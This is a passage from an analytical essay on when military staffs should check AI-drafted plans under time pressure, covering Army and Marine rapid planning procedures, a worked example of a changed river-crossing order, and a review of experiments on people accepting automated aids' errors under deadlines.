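The same reviewer improves the weaker tool's results because there are more faults to catch and fewer sound plans to reject by mistake. With the stronger tool, rewriting by hand helps only if the reviewer wrongly rejects less than about 1.3 percent of sound plans. Even a reviewer who caught every fault would have to wrongly reject less than 3 percent of them.

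The last column shows that much of the harm comes from what happens after a rejection. When the staff replaces a rejected plan with the tool's next one, a false alarm does little damage, because the next plan is probably sound too. This again assumes that the two plans do not share a fault. The staff could also require reviewers to name the conflict, such as an infrared sensor paired with a cloudy forecast, before rejecting a plan. People also override accurate aids in laboratory experiments, so the risk is not limited to this example.

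The tool's remaining errors may be hard to find even if its error rate is low. Developers tend to fix obvious errors first, and Breaking Defense noted after DASH-2 that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in that round, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it proposed options he would not have thought of, but those are also the options he would be least able to check.

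The percentages also count every failed plan equally. People's plans might fail because a tanker arrives late, while the tool's few failures might send an aircraft within range of a missile battery. Under the expected-cost test, a five-minute review that catches 44 percent of faults and raises no false alarms is worthwhile for the 97 percent tool if a failed plan does more harm than losing about 6 hours 20 minutes of the reviewers' time. For the 70 percent tool, the threshold is 38 minutes. A staff could reasonably leave the better tool's plan for a routine refueling unchecked, but a plan for a strike near friendly troops would still need a review.

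The DASH reports do not give enough information to judge how well operators reviewed plans. The final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared people working without the software to people using it, and measured quality as well as speed, but the published accuracy figures are for the software's recommendations, not the plans that operators finally chose. The organizers could measure how well operators review plans by planting known faults in some plans and recording how many faults the operators caught and how many sound plans they rejected.

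### Why the next mission may have a different error rate

The 97 percent is the best tool's score, and the best of seven scores can be partly luck. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with 90 percent of their plans viable in the long run, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would score 29 or 30, which is 97 percent or better, is 76 percent. The Air Force has not published the number of plans, so luck could have played a larger or smaller role in the real result.

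The best tool's high score was probably not all luck. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind it had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. That preparation could plausibly explain the score, but somebody would have to repeat it for a new mission, with new weapons data and a new commander's guidance. The one-minute planning time does not appear to include this work. DASH also used unclassified approximations of real performance data, so an operational tool would need different data. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

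An average can also hide large differences between missions. Suppose a tool's plans fail 1 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent of the time under cloud. If 7 percent of the test problems involve cloud, the overall failure rate is about 3 percent, and the tool scores 97 percent. A staff planning under cloud should use 30 percent for p, the chance of a serious error, which is ten times the overall rate.

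To estimate p for itself, a staff would have to review plans for problems like the ones it expects to face. Problems set in clear weather would not help a staff that has to plan under cloud. If the staff reviewed plans for 99 different problems and found no fault, it could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 3 percent. The problems should be different because plans for the same problem may share a fault. At five minutes per plan, the review would take 8 hours 15 minutes, so the staff should do it in training.

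## Rapid decisions during an operation, and the analysis that gets dropped

An Army headquarters may also have only minutes to choose a plan once an operation is under way. Bridges fall, units arrive late, and the enemy appears in unexpected places. The MDMP takes too long for most of these problems, so staffs use the rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP) to change the existing order.

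### How the RDSP works

In the U.S. Army staff guide, the MDMP aims for the optimal solution, while the RDSP aims for a timely and effective one that fits the commander's intent, the mission and the existing concept of operations. The guide's reason is that conditions keep changing, and a course of action can go out of date before anyone has chosen it. Much of the work may be mental rather than written. The process has five steps:

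1. Compare the current situation to the order. Each section uses its running estimate to look for variances, which are differences from what the order expected, such as a failed river crossing or a fuel shortage.
2. Determine what type of decision is required. The chief of operations can handle a minor variance by adjusting control measures. The commander normally decides on anything that changes the concept of operations.
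3. Develop a course of action. Planners screen ideas against the mission, the commander's intent, the current positions of units and limits such as supplies.
4. Refine and validate the course of action.
5. Implement it. The staff usually issues a fragmentary order. A commander in a hurry may give it by voice, and headquarters from battalion upward then confirm it in writing.

Leaders can do the first two steps in either order or together. They repeat the last three until the commander has an acceptable course of action.

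In the fourth step, the built-in check, the operations cell tests whether the new course of action is feasible, suitable and acceptable, and the commander and staff normally wargame it in their heads. Each section asks whether the change is feasible in its own field, what the section would have to do differently and which other sections would be affected. If the course of action would not solve the problem, the staff modifies it or develops another.

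A mental wargame is a weaker check when a language model has drafted the change. Officers who work out a detour themselves have usually thought about the traffic on it, but those who only read the model's version may not have. The wargame leaves no record, so nobody else can tell whether they did. A staff could have each section chief report one specific finding, such as "the detour adds 14 kilometers, and the tanks have fuel for 60." This takes seconds and shows that somebody did the calculation.

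The guide recommends rehearsing the RDSP until it becomes a battle drill, a trained response that needs few orders. In its sample drill for a missing soldier or a downed aircraft, the operations cell first receives and confirms the report. The fires cell has to set up a no-fire area around the site and the survivors. In a drill like this, a staff chooses its most important checks in advance, when it has time to think.

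### Six hours from order to launch

The Marine Corps relies even more on preparation. A Marine expeditionary unit is a force of roughly 2,200 Marines and sailors, usually aboard amphibious ships, that responds to crises. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) describes its Rapid Response Planning Process, which lets the unit begin a mission within six hours of receiving it. The manual's sample timeline runs as follows:

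| Hours and minutes | Work |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:50 | Frame the problem and brief the wider staff |
| 0:50–1:10 | Develop courses of action |
| 1:10–1:30 | Wargame and compare them, then decide |
| 1:30–3:00 | Write the order and check it |
| 3:00–4:00 | Hold the confirmation brief |
| 4:00–6:00 | Run drills |

The wargame, the comparison and the decision take 20 minutes, or 8 percent of the four hours before the drills. Under the Army's rule of thumb, they would take 72 to 84 minutes.

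The Marines can be this quick because they do much of the analysis before they receive a mission. Before they deploy, they plan and rehearse likely missions, such as evacuations and disaster relief. The standard procedure for each type of mission lists the units, equipment and ammunition, with an execution checklist and code words. Standard ammunition packages are already stored in the ships' magazines, and intelligence officers keep folders on places where a crisis seems possible. When an order comes, planners can concentrate on what is unique to the situation.

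The staff also does more checking in the 20 minutes than it might seem. Each staff officer works from a prepared list of considerations and makes an independent estimate. An intelligence officer usually assesses the plan as the enemy commander would see it. The mission commander speaks last to avoid influencing the others. If ten officers work at once, they provide 200 minutes of specialist attention in total.

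Two more checks follow. As the staff writes the order, it compares the order with its annexes and with the orders of other headquarters. At the confirmation brief, the people who will carry out the mission hear the whole plan, and the staff must resolve or plan for any conflict before the brief ends.

The method works less well for units without this preparation. The manual warns that they need more time at every step and that staff turnover slows planning. A rehearsed procedure can also be wrong for the situation. For example, an evacuation checklist that assumes a working airfield won't help much if the runway is flooded.

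The rapid response planning process has been judged favorably in at least one real crisis. *Rapid Planning for the Maritime Component Commander* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2013) reports that after the 2010 Haiti earthquake, the 22nd Marine Expeditionary Unit planned notably faster than other parts of the task force, and its products were still complete and professional. The report does not count errors, however, and disaster relief is one of the missions these units rehearse. Units still train their staffs in the process before they need it. *15th MEU Conducts Rapid Response Planning Process Primer* (Twaddell, 2025) describes one such course at Camp Pendleton.

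A staff could prepare language models for the same role. Officers could have a model draft a template for each likely mission, then check the templates thoroughly during training. In a crisis, the model would fill in only the new details, so the officers would have far less to check.

### The analysis that divisions already skip

Staffs also drop checks when AI is not involved. In a January 2026 paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned that does not mention AI, Harrell reports that divisions did not conduct course of action analysis, the wargaming step, in most of the warfighter exercises Army trainers observed. The plans cell handed over an untested and unrefined concept, and units fought with products that lacked the detail to synchronize their operations.

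Orders production had a similar problem. Staff sections tended to drop digital files into a folder, and a planner then compiled them, filled in some blanks and published the result. Harrell states flatly that this does not work. The paper recommends that the division's operations officer, whose name is on each fragmentary order, review it before publication and make the sections deliver their parts on time.

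These findings show that many divisions skipped wargaming even when they wrote their drafts by hand. A division that publishes a model's draft without wargaming it should therefore be compared with what staffs actually do, rather than with the full seven steps.

But skipping the analysis can be a bad decision even if it is common. Harrell does not report how many exercises the trainers watched or how much harm the missing analysis did, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether skipping it was worthwhile. The number of exercises may also be small, since the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) draws on four exercises for a whole year.

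A language model could easily take over compiling the folder, but that might make errors harder to see. A planner who fills in a missing crossing time by hand knows it was missing, but a model might supply a plausible time that the officer reading the order would have no reason to question. A staff should instruct the model to mark every gap and leave it empty.

### How far time pressure is the cause

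Harrell gives three main explanations for the missing analysis, and only part of the problem comes from the clock.

The first is manning. The future operations cell, which plans the next fight, has five authorized positions. It is supposed to borrow specialists from other sections, but they tend to stay with their own work. Harrell rejects a shortage of people as an excuse, because some divisions have more than 580 authorized personnel. The plans cell has nine positions, so the two cells together have 14, or 2.4 percent of 580. Doubling both would require moving another 14 people.

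Meetings are also badly designed for the work. The plans cell typically has one working group a day, although it may need to complete several planning steps in that time. The future operations cell typically has no working group of its own, so it has no time set aside for a wargame. Divisions also try to develop and analyze a course of action in the same session. Harrell objects that a course of action has to be finished before it can be analyzed.

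Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole MDMP and considers it unrealistic to complete the process every day. In its 2025 observations, the Center for Army Lessons Learned put more weight on limits in people and resources than on time. Units that divided their staff equally between the two planning cells often found that neither could do its job.

However, staffs create some of the time pressure themselves. Most divisions in the 2025 observations planned by day and fought at night, when most of their decision-makers were resting. They also did not fully develop branch plans, which are prepared responses to possible events. A staff without a branch plan has to invent one during the crisis. The center advises divisions to hold fewer meetings during intense fighting and to build templates in advance for common operations, such as river crossings.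 The second recommendation resembles the Marines' method.

Time pressure looks like a contributing cause rather than the main one. The airborne battalion that Pitts watched had weeks to examine its airfield plan and still left the hardest part untested. Neither publication compares divisions that had more time with divisions that had less, so the evidence can't cleanly separate the causes. A trainer could test this by giving one division an extra twelve hours and another a scheduled wargame with named participants, then seeing which did the analysis.

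If officers skip the wargame because they are busy drafting, a model that drafts for them could give them time for it. But if they skip it because it isn't on the schedule, they will probably spend the saved hours on something else.

### Changing an order with 30 minutes left

An Army task sheet hosted by the University of Toledo limits a fragmentary order to the parts of the original order that have changed. This format suggests saving time by checking only the changes. The following example uses invented numbers to show when that is reasonable.

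The five-battalion brigade from the earlier examples is driving toward a river at night. Under its order, 2nd Battalion will cross the north bridge. Thirty minutes before the battalion reaches the turnoff, scouts report that the bridge is down. The operations officer decides to send the battalion over the south bridge, behind 1st Battalion, and has a language model draft the fragmentary order.

Suppose the new plan (the original order with its changes) contains 200 facts, such as places, times and unit names. These facts fall into three groups.

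| Facts | Examples | Number | Chance that each is wrong | Expected errors | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the change | The objective, radio frequencies, which units belong to the brigade | 186 | 0.1% | 0.19 | 46.5 min |
| Newly written | The south bridge, the route to it, the crossing time | 8 | 3% | 0.24 | 8 min |
| Unchanged in the text but affected | Smoke shells aimed at the north bridge, the ambulance route, the hour of the attack | 6 | 25% | 1.5 | 6 min |

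The staff can reuse the 186 unaffected facts without rechecking them because officers checked them when they wrote the original order. Checking them again would take longer than the half hour available and would find about 0.2 errors on average. Checking the other 14 facts would take 14 minutes and find about 1.7 errors on average, leaving 16 minutes to draft, correct and send the order.

The six affected facts are the most dangerous, although the model has not written anything new about them. The artillery schedule was correct an hour ago, but its smoke would now hide an empty bridge and leave the battalion exposed at the other one. An officer who checks only the new wording will miss this. The RDSP's fourth step is well suited to finding such errors because it requires the fire support officer to ask how the detour affects the artillery plan and the medical officer to ask how it affects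 the ambulances. If they work at the same time, the check takes less than six minutes.

The model might also alter a fact that should have stayed the same, especially if it rewrites the whole order. For example, it could change a radio frequency in a paragraph that nobody expects to be different. The staff can have the model write only the changes, or use an ordinary program to list every difference between the two versions in seconds. An officer should restore the original wording wherever nobody asked for a change.

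Checking only the changes is safe only if the original order is still sound. The first step of the RDSP is a partial test of that, because it compares the order with the current situation. If a flood destroyed the north bridge, most of the order probably still holds, though someone should ask about the south bridge. If enemy engineers blew it up, the brigade may be wrong about where the enemy is, and the enemy may be waiting at the south bridge. For this reason, Harrell wants the future operations cell to revisit a plan's assumptions and use new reports to settle which were true.

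Somebody must also have checked the original order, which isn't the case if the division compiled it from a folder with no wargame or review. If 5 percent of the 186 facts were wrong, the order would contain about nine errors. The staff still couldn't check them all in half an hour, so it should start with the facts that 2nd Battalion will use in the next few hours.

Even a well-checked order gets less reliable as changes accumulate. If each fragmentary order has a 10 percent chance of leaving an outdated fact in the plan, the plan has a 41 percent chance of containing at least one after five changes. A staff that has been checking only the changes should therefore reread the full current plan when the fighting slows.

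### Late orders and errors nobody can undo

There is a good argument for sending the order even if some checks remain. If even a correct order arrives ten minutes late, 2nd Battalion will have passed the turnoff and will have to turn a column of vehicles around on a narrow road in the dark. Subordinate units also need time to plan. The foreword to Perez's paper on company planning describes leaders who have one to two hours to plan after a fragmentary order, short of sleep and without a full understanding of the enemy. If a brigade spends another 15 minutes checking, a company with one hour to plan loses a quarter of that time.

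Some errors are irreversible. If the order gives the wrong road, a radio call can correct it, and the battalion might lose two hours. But a correction is too late once the artillery has fired on the south bridge while the battalion is crossing. Suppose a three-minute check finds four in five errors and delays all five battalions, for a total loss of 0.25 unit-hours. If a wrong road loses 2 unit-hours, the check is worthwhile only when more than about 16 percent of drafts contain that error. If the commander treats shelling the battalion as equivalent to losing 500 unit-hours, the break-even rate for that error is about 0.06 percent.

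But the brigade doesn't have to send everything at once. The operations officer can check the new route and give it to 2nd Battalion by voice, while the artillery holds its fire near both bridges until the fire support officer has checked the schedule. The written order can follow. This meets the deadline for the turn without rushing the artillery check, but the battalion may have to wait for its smoke or cross without it.

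Delay can do permanent harm too. A column that halts at a broken bridge is an easy target for enemy artillery, so the staff can't assume that waiting is the safe choice. It has to compare the harm from a wrong instruction with the harm from a late one, and consider which it could still repair.

Once the order is out, the battalion commander can repeat it back over the radio: south bridge, behind 1st Battalion, at the new time. The U.S. Army guide includes confirmation briefs and backbriefs in the RDSP's last step when time permits. A short readback catches a misheard instruction while the vehicles keep moving, but not a wrong crossing time in the order itself, so someone at brigade still has to check that time against 1st Battalion's.

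## Experiments on AI advice under short deadlines

A deadline could lead people to accept bad advice that they would otherwise have rejected, which would lower d, the chance that a check finds an error. The arithmetic in the broken-bridge example, where officers had 14 facts to check before the order went out, did not include this effect. Researchers have tested for it since the 2000s by giving people a task, an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, and a time limit. Most of the aids were image-recognition programs or simple algorithms, and most of the deadlines were a minute or less.

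### Agreement, accepted errors and accuracy

These experiments use three measures that are easy to confuse. Agreement is how often people's final answers match the aid's. Acceptance of errors is how often they match when the aid is wrong, and it is the only one of the three that measures overreliance. Final accuracy is how often people working with the aid get the right answer.

Suppose a model drafts 100 march times for a brigade and 90 are right. An officer with plenty of time accepts 85 of the right times and 4 of the wrong ones, corrects the other 6 errors, and mistakenly changes 5 right times. In the end, 91 times are right. On a deadline, the same officer accepts 88 of the right times and 7 of the wrong ones. The officer's agreement with the model rises from 89 to 95 percent, and the share of errors accepted rises from 40 to 70 percent. Yet 91 of the final times are still right, because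 the officer misses three more errors but also mistakenly changes three fewer right times.

The same habits would be harmful with a poor model. If only 50 of the 100 times were right and the officer accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, about 77 of the final times would be right with plenty of time and about 64 on a deadline.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) found that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were in a hurry. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found a smaller benefit when the targets were easy to spot, probably because people who can find targets on their own have less to gain from an aid.

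### Strike planning and drone attacks

Two experiments used military tasks, but neither shows whether a deadline makes people accept more errors. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) analyzes results from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who assigned missiles to missions. In the calm condition, they had five minutes. In the time-pressure condition, an order reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. Participants could use an algorithm whose plans always met the fixed requirements, such as warhead type, but were usually not the best available.

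Under pressure, the odds that participants would call the algorithm more often doubled (95 percent confidence interval, 1.16 to 3.42). Performance did not differ significantly. The algorithm never produced an invalid plan, so participants had no outright errors to accept. The new priorities gave them another reason to call it, because their old plans were out of date. Giving some participants the same order with five minutes left would have separated the effect of pressure from that of the new priorities.

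Some participants used the algorithm too little. Several told Boussemart and colleagues afterward that they should have called it when the priorities changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant with the best score under pressure called the algorithm and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 percent of those that clearly did not, and 60 percent of those that set a military gain against a risk to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report only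 one significant influence on attacks, the type of scenario.

Participants did feel less responsible when they had AI advice and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second deadline and 70.8 with a 4-second deadline. Salatino and colleagues link the effect of the deadline to overreliance, but their results do not establish that link. The researchers do not report how often the AI was right or how often participants followed it, and people can feel less responsible while checking just as carefully. The steady attack rate does not rule out overreliance either. If the AI recommended attacking about as often as holding back, participants could have followed it more closely without changing their overall rate.

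Salatino and colleagues also summarize a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that did measure accepted errors. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. They caught fewer mistakes in the advice when they had 12 seconds.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

The effect of a deadline seems to depend on whether people have already formed an opinion when the advice arrives. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, asked participants to screen X-rays of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had a highly reliable or less reliable aid. When the advice came first, the shorter limit reduced performance with and without an aid. When participants inspected the image before seeing the advice, the shorter limit harmed only those working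 alone.

The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and a person with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. This happens when people overrule correct advice more often than they catch wrong advice. If an aid is right 95 times in 100, a screener who catches two of its five errors but overrules six correct answers lowers accuracy to 91 percent.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest figures on AI errors that people accepted. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's accuracy was 70 percent. The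 researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant gave the same wrong or inferior answer as the AI.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a timer that recommended finishing each one in 60 seconds. When the advice came first, the timer raised the share of faulty recommendations that people accepted from 41 to 59 percent. When people answered before seeing the advice, the timer raised that share only from 36 to 44 percent.

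Accuracy fell much less, from 77 percent without the timer to 74 percent with it when participants saw the advice first. Without AI, accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent. The AI's benefit therefore grew from 11 to 23 percentage points, even though participants accepted more of its errors.

They also finished faster. With advice first, the average puzzle took 76 seconds without the timer and 41 with it. Hurrying saved 35 seconds and lowered accuracy by three percentage points, so by the expected-cost test it was worthwhile unless a wrong answer did more harm than losing about 19 minutes. The three-point difference is small and comes from separate groups of people, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower. But the example shows how accepting more errors can still be worthwhile. A clumsy sentence in a weather summary would do less harm than losing 19 minutes, but sending a battalion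 down the wrong road would easily do more.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant increase in accepted errors with a timer. When the advice came first, the rate was 51 percent without the timer and 56 percent with it. The same people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and they kept working fast after the timer was removed, so the untimed blocks were a poor baseline. Staff who learn to skim model drafts in a crisis might likewise keep skimming them on quiet days.

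Participants who accepted many faulty recommendations in the first half of the experiment tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these participants were right 55 percent of the time when the advice came first and 70 percent when it came after their own answer. Participants who accepted fewer faulty recommendations were about as accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first. A headquarters could plant errors in training drafts to see which officers miss many of them, then ask only those officers to make their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

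The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the task it shortens. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), as summarized by Swaroop and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to form their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it. People who run out of time may simply keep the answer they already have, which is their own if they answered first and the AI's if the advice came first. That would explain both this result and the one from the logic puzzles.

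### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were students or paid volunteers, but *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The professionals estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real detection program that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum required for a type of DNA test.

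In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7 percent), people abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. Of these cases, 19 came from the 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 from the 280 without it, so time pressure did not change how often this happened.

The 7 percent is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had started out wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. But pathologists may give a different answer after two weeks even without AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the 38 cases.

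Time pressure did increase agreement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analyzed the same data further, using a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced participants gave the advice less weight.

When wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But each average is based on 19 cases, and the errors varied so widely that a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

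Across all the images, the AI made estimates more accurate. Under the countdown, the average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, which was not a significant change. Yet when pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25 percent threshold, they made 38 correct judgments wrong and corrected only 29 wrong ones. This AI might therefore be less useful to a laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold than to one that needs the percentage.

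People can accept many AI errors even when they have no deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were always right in the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. In the next 40 cases, 12 suggestions were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. These figures cover only cases with wrong advice, which partly explains why the effect looks so much larger than 7 percent.

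### More agreement without clearly more accepted errors

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report all three measures in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their own answer.

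Participants changed their answers in 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second view and 14.8 percent after a ten-second view. The rate was higher after the shorter view partly because participants' first answers were worse, so they conflicted more often with an aid that was usually right. Final accuracy was 77.6 percent after two seconds and 79.8 percent after ten, both well below the aid's score.

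When the aid was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy by 44 percent of its starting level after a two-second view and by 31 percent after a ten-second view. The difference was not statistically significant, but the aid made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The photographs disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants had only their memory and their confidence to go on. When the aid was wrong, those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the aid's answer in 33 percent of trials, while those who had been "definitely" sure switched in 6.7 percent. A staff officer in an unfamiliar job is likely to guess more often, but can usually reopen the source.

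### Raising the stakes instead of shortening the time

Commanders who worry about unchecked drafts may tell their staffs that mistakes will have serious consequences. Haduong and Smith (2024) compared this kind of pressure with a deadline in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

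Participants earned 50 cents for each right answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and in another they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. The penalty made them spend 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but accuracy barely changed. Participants who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict also became somewhat less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

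The 30-second limit did more harm. People finished in about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 when they had no limit, so they rushed even though they had time left. Their accuracy fell, and they became worse at taking good advice and rejecting bad advice, although the type of pressure significantly predicted only accuracy in the statistical models. One participant described simply going along with the AI in the timed cases.

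The task may explain why greater care helped so little. People detect fake reviews only about 55 percent of the time, so reading for another ten seconds helps them little. An officer who spends longer on a fuel request can look up the right figure in the supply report. Higher stakes may therefore help more on a staff than they did here, if the officer uses the extra time to consult a source instead of rereading the draft. A penalty of 80 cents is also a much smaller stake than responsibility for a battalion.

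### Language models as the adviser

Haduong and Smith's experiment also comes closest to testing language-model text under a short deadline. About a third of their participants saw a ChatGPT-written explanation of the AI's verdict. The researchers could prompt ChatGPT to justify either verdict on the same review, so even wrong verdicts came with fluent explanations. Without added pressure, these explanations helped people use the advice appropriately, but the benefit disappeared under either kind of pressure.

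No experiment yet seems to combine a language model's own advice with a deadline of seconds. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) is a related study. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

Some findings about older aids recur with language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Luggage screeners also failed to get the full benefit of their older aids. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another trial in which physicians followed a language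 model even when it was wrong. Neither finding shows how a deadline would affect physicians' use of the model.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out what time pressure changed in the experiments that report at least two of the measures.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the aid | Agreement | Accepted errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 70% | Not reported | Rose from 41% to 59% | 77% to 74% |
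| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | 70% | Not reported | Rose from 36% to 44% | 79% to 76% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | High on about half of the images | Rose | No change in frequency | No significant change with AI |
| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | Rose | No significant change | Slightly lower |
| Haduong and Smith | 50% | Not reported | Rose, but not significantly | Fell |

Part of the disagreement over accepted errors comes from how many errors the participants saw. In the logic puzzles, 40 percent of recommendations were faulty, so a person taking 41 seconds per puzzle would see about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, 12 of them with faulty advice. Participants in the face-matching experiment saw only two errors at each time limit, so it could detect only a large effect. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that deadlines are harmless.

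One drawback of a high error rate is that people who keep seeing bad advice may become suspicious. An officer whose model has been right for two weeks may check less carefully than someone solving puzzles with an AI that is often wrong.

Time pressure can also weaken distrust. In a master's thesis, *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) gave 74 participants AI advice that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. With enough time, people were averse to the less accurate advice. A deadline reduced that aversion but did not make them rely more on the more accurate advice. Whether less aversion helps depends on how well people would do alone, since advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still useful to someone who is right 55 percent of the time.

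Salatino and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments as showing that people agreed with many incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiments as an example of reduced reliance under time pressure. Both descriptions can be true, because people can reject more good advice while still accepting a lot of bad advice.

The experiments give fairly good evidence that time pressure makes people agree with an aid more often. The evidence that it also makes them accept more of the aid's errors is weaker, though it is strongest when the advice comes first. Final accuracy depends mainly on whether the aid is better than the hurried person. An officer with seconds to choose might do best to accept the plan of a tool as good as the best one in DASH-3, but would do better without an unreliable tool.

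### From seconds to staff hours

Unlike these participants, a staff officer with an hour can open the division's order, call a logistics officer or spend five minutes on the two road junctions that matter most. In most of the experiments, all the evidence was on one screen and the deadline limited how long people could look at it. The 59 percent figure from the logic puzzles is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a brigade staff would accept.

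The deadlines in these experiments also differ from those a staff faces. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases they must finish, rather than from a countdown on each. A staff similarly has perhaps a dozen products due by the same hour. Its officers must decide which products to check at all, a choice that none of these experiments gave people.

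The short tasks are a better guide to changes during an operation. The strike planners had 90 seconds to replace a plan that a new order had made obsolete, much like an operations officer who learns that a bridge is down. Several felt too rushed to use the algorithm when it would have helped, which suggests that staffs should rehearse when to use a model as well as how to check it.

Whether people see advice before or after forming their own judgment probably also matters over longer periods. An officer who opens a model's draft first is in the same position as the people who saw the AI's answer before solving the puzzle. Writing a full estimate first would use up most of the time the model saves, but an officer could note a few expected figures in two minutes. In the earlier fuel example, an officer who had first written "four days, so about 600,000 more" would notice at once that the draft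 requested too little. An officer who read the draft first might check its arithmetic, find it correct and never ask how long the operation would last.

A trial with real staffs could test this by planting errors in model-drafted estimates and giving officers either 20 minutes or an hour to review them. It should also record what they check. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had participants uncover each X-ray with a mouse, which showed how much of the image they had inspected before deciding. A staff trial could similarly log which source documents each officer opened.

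## A document-based decision with ten or thirty minutes

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee gave 393 people a task much closer to a staff estimate. Participants read seven documents of uneven reliability and wrote a reasoned decision, some with a chatbot and some without. They had 10 or 30 minutes, long enough to reopen a source and look something up.

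### Seven documents and a chatbot

Each participant played a city council member. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to accept or reject the offer and explain why, using only the documents provided. These were a map of the contaminated areas, a leaked company estimate of cleanup costs, a newspaper report of a stormy public meeting, an opposition group's pamphlet, a government brochure on the chemical, a union resolution supporting the offer, and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. In their answer key, the researchers rated the pamphlet and the newspaper report as untrustworthy and the interview as irrelevant.

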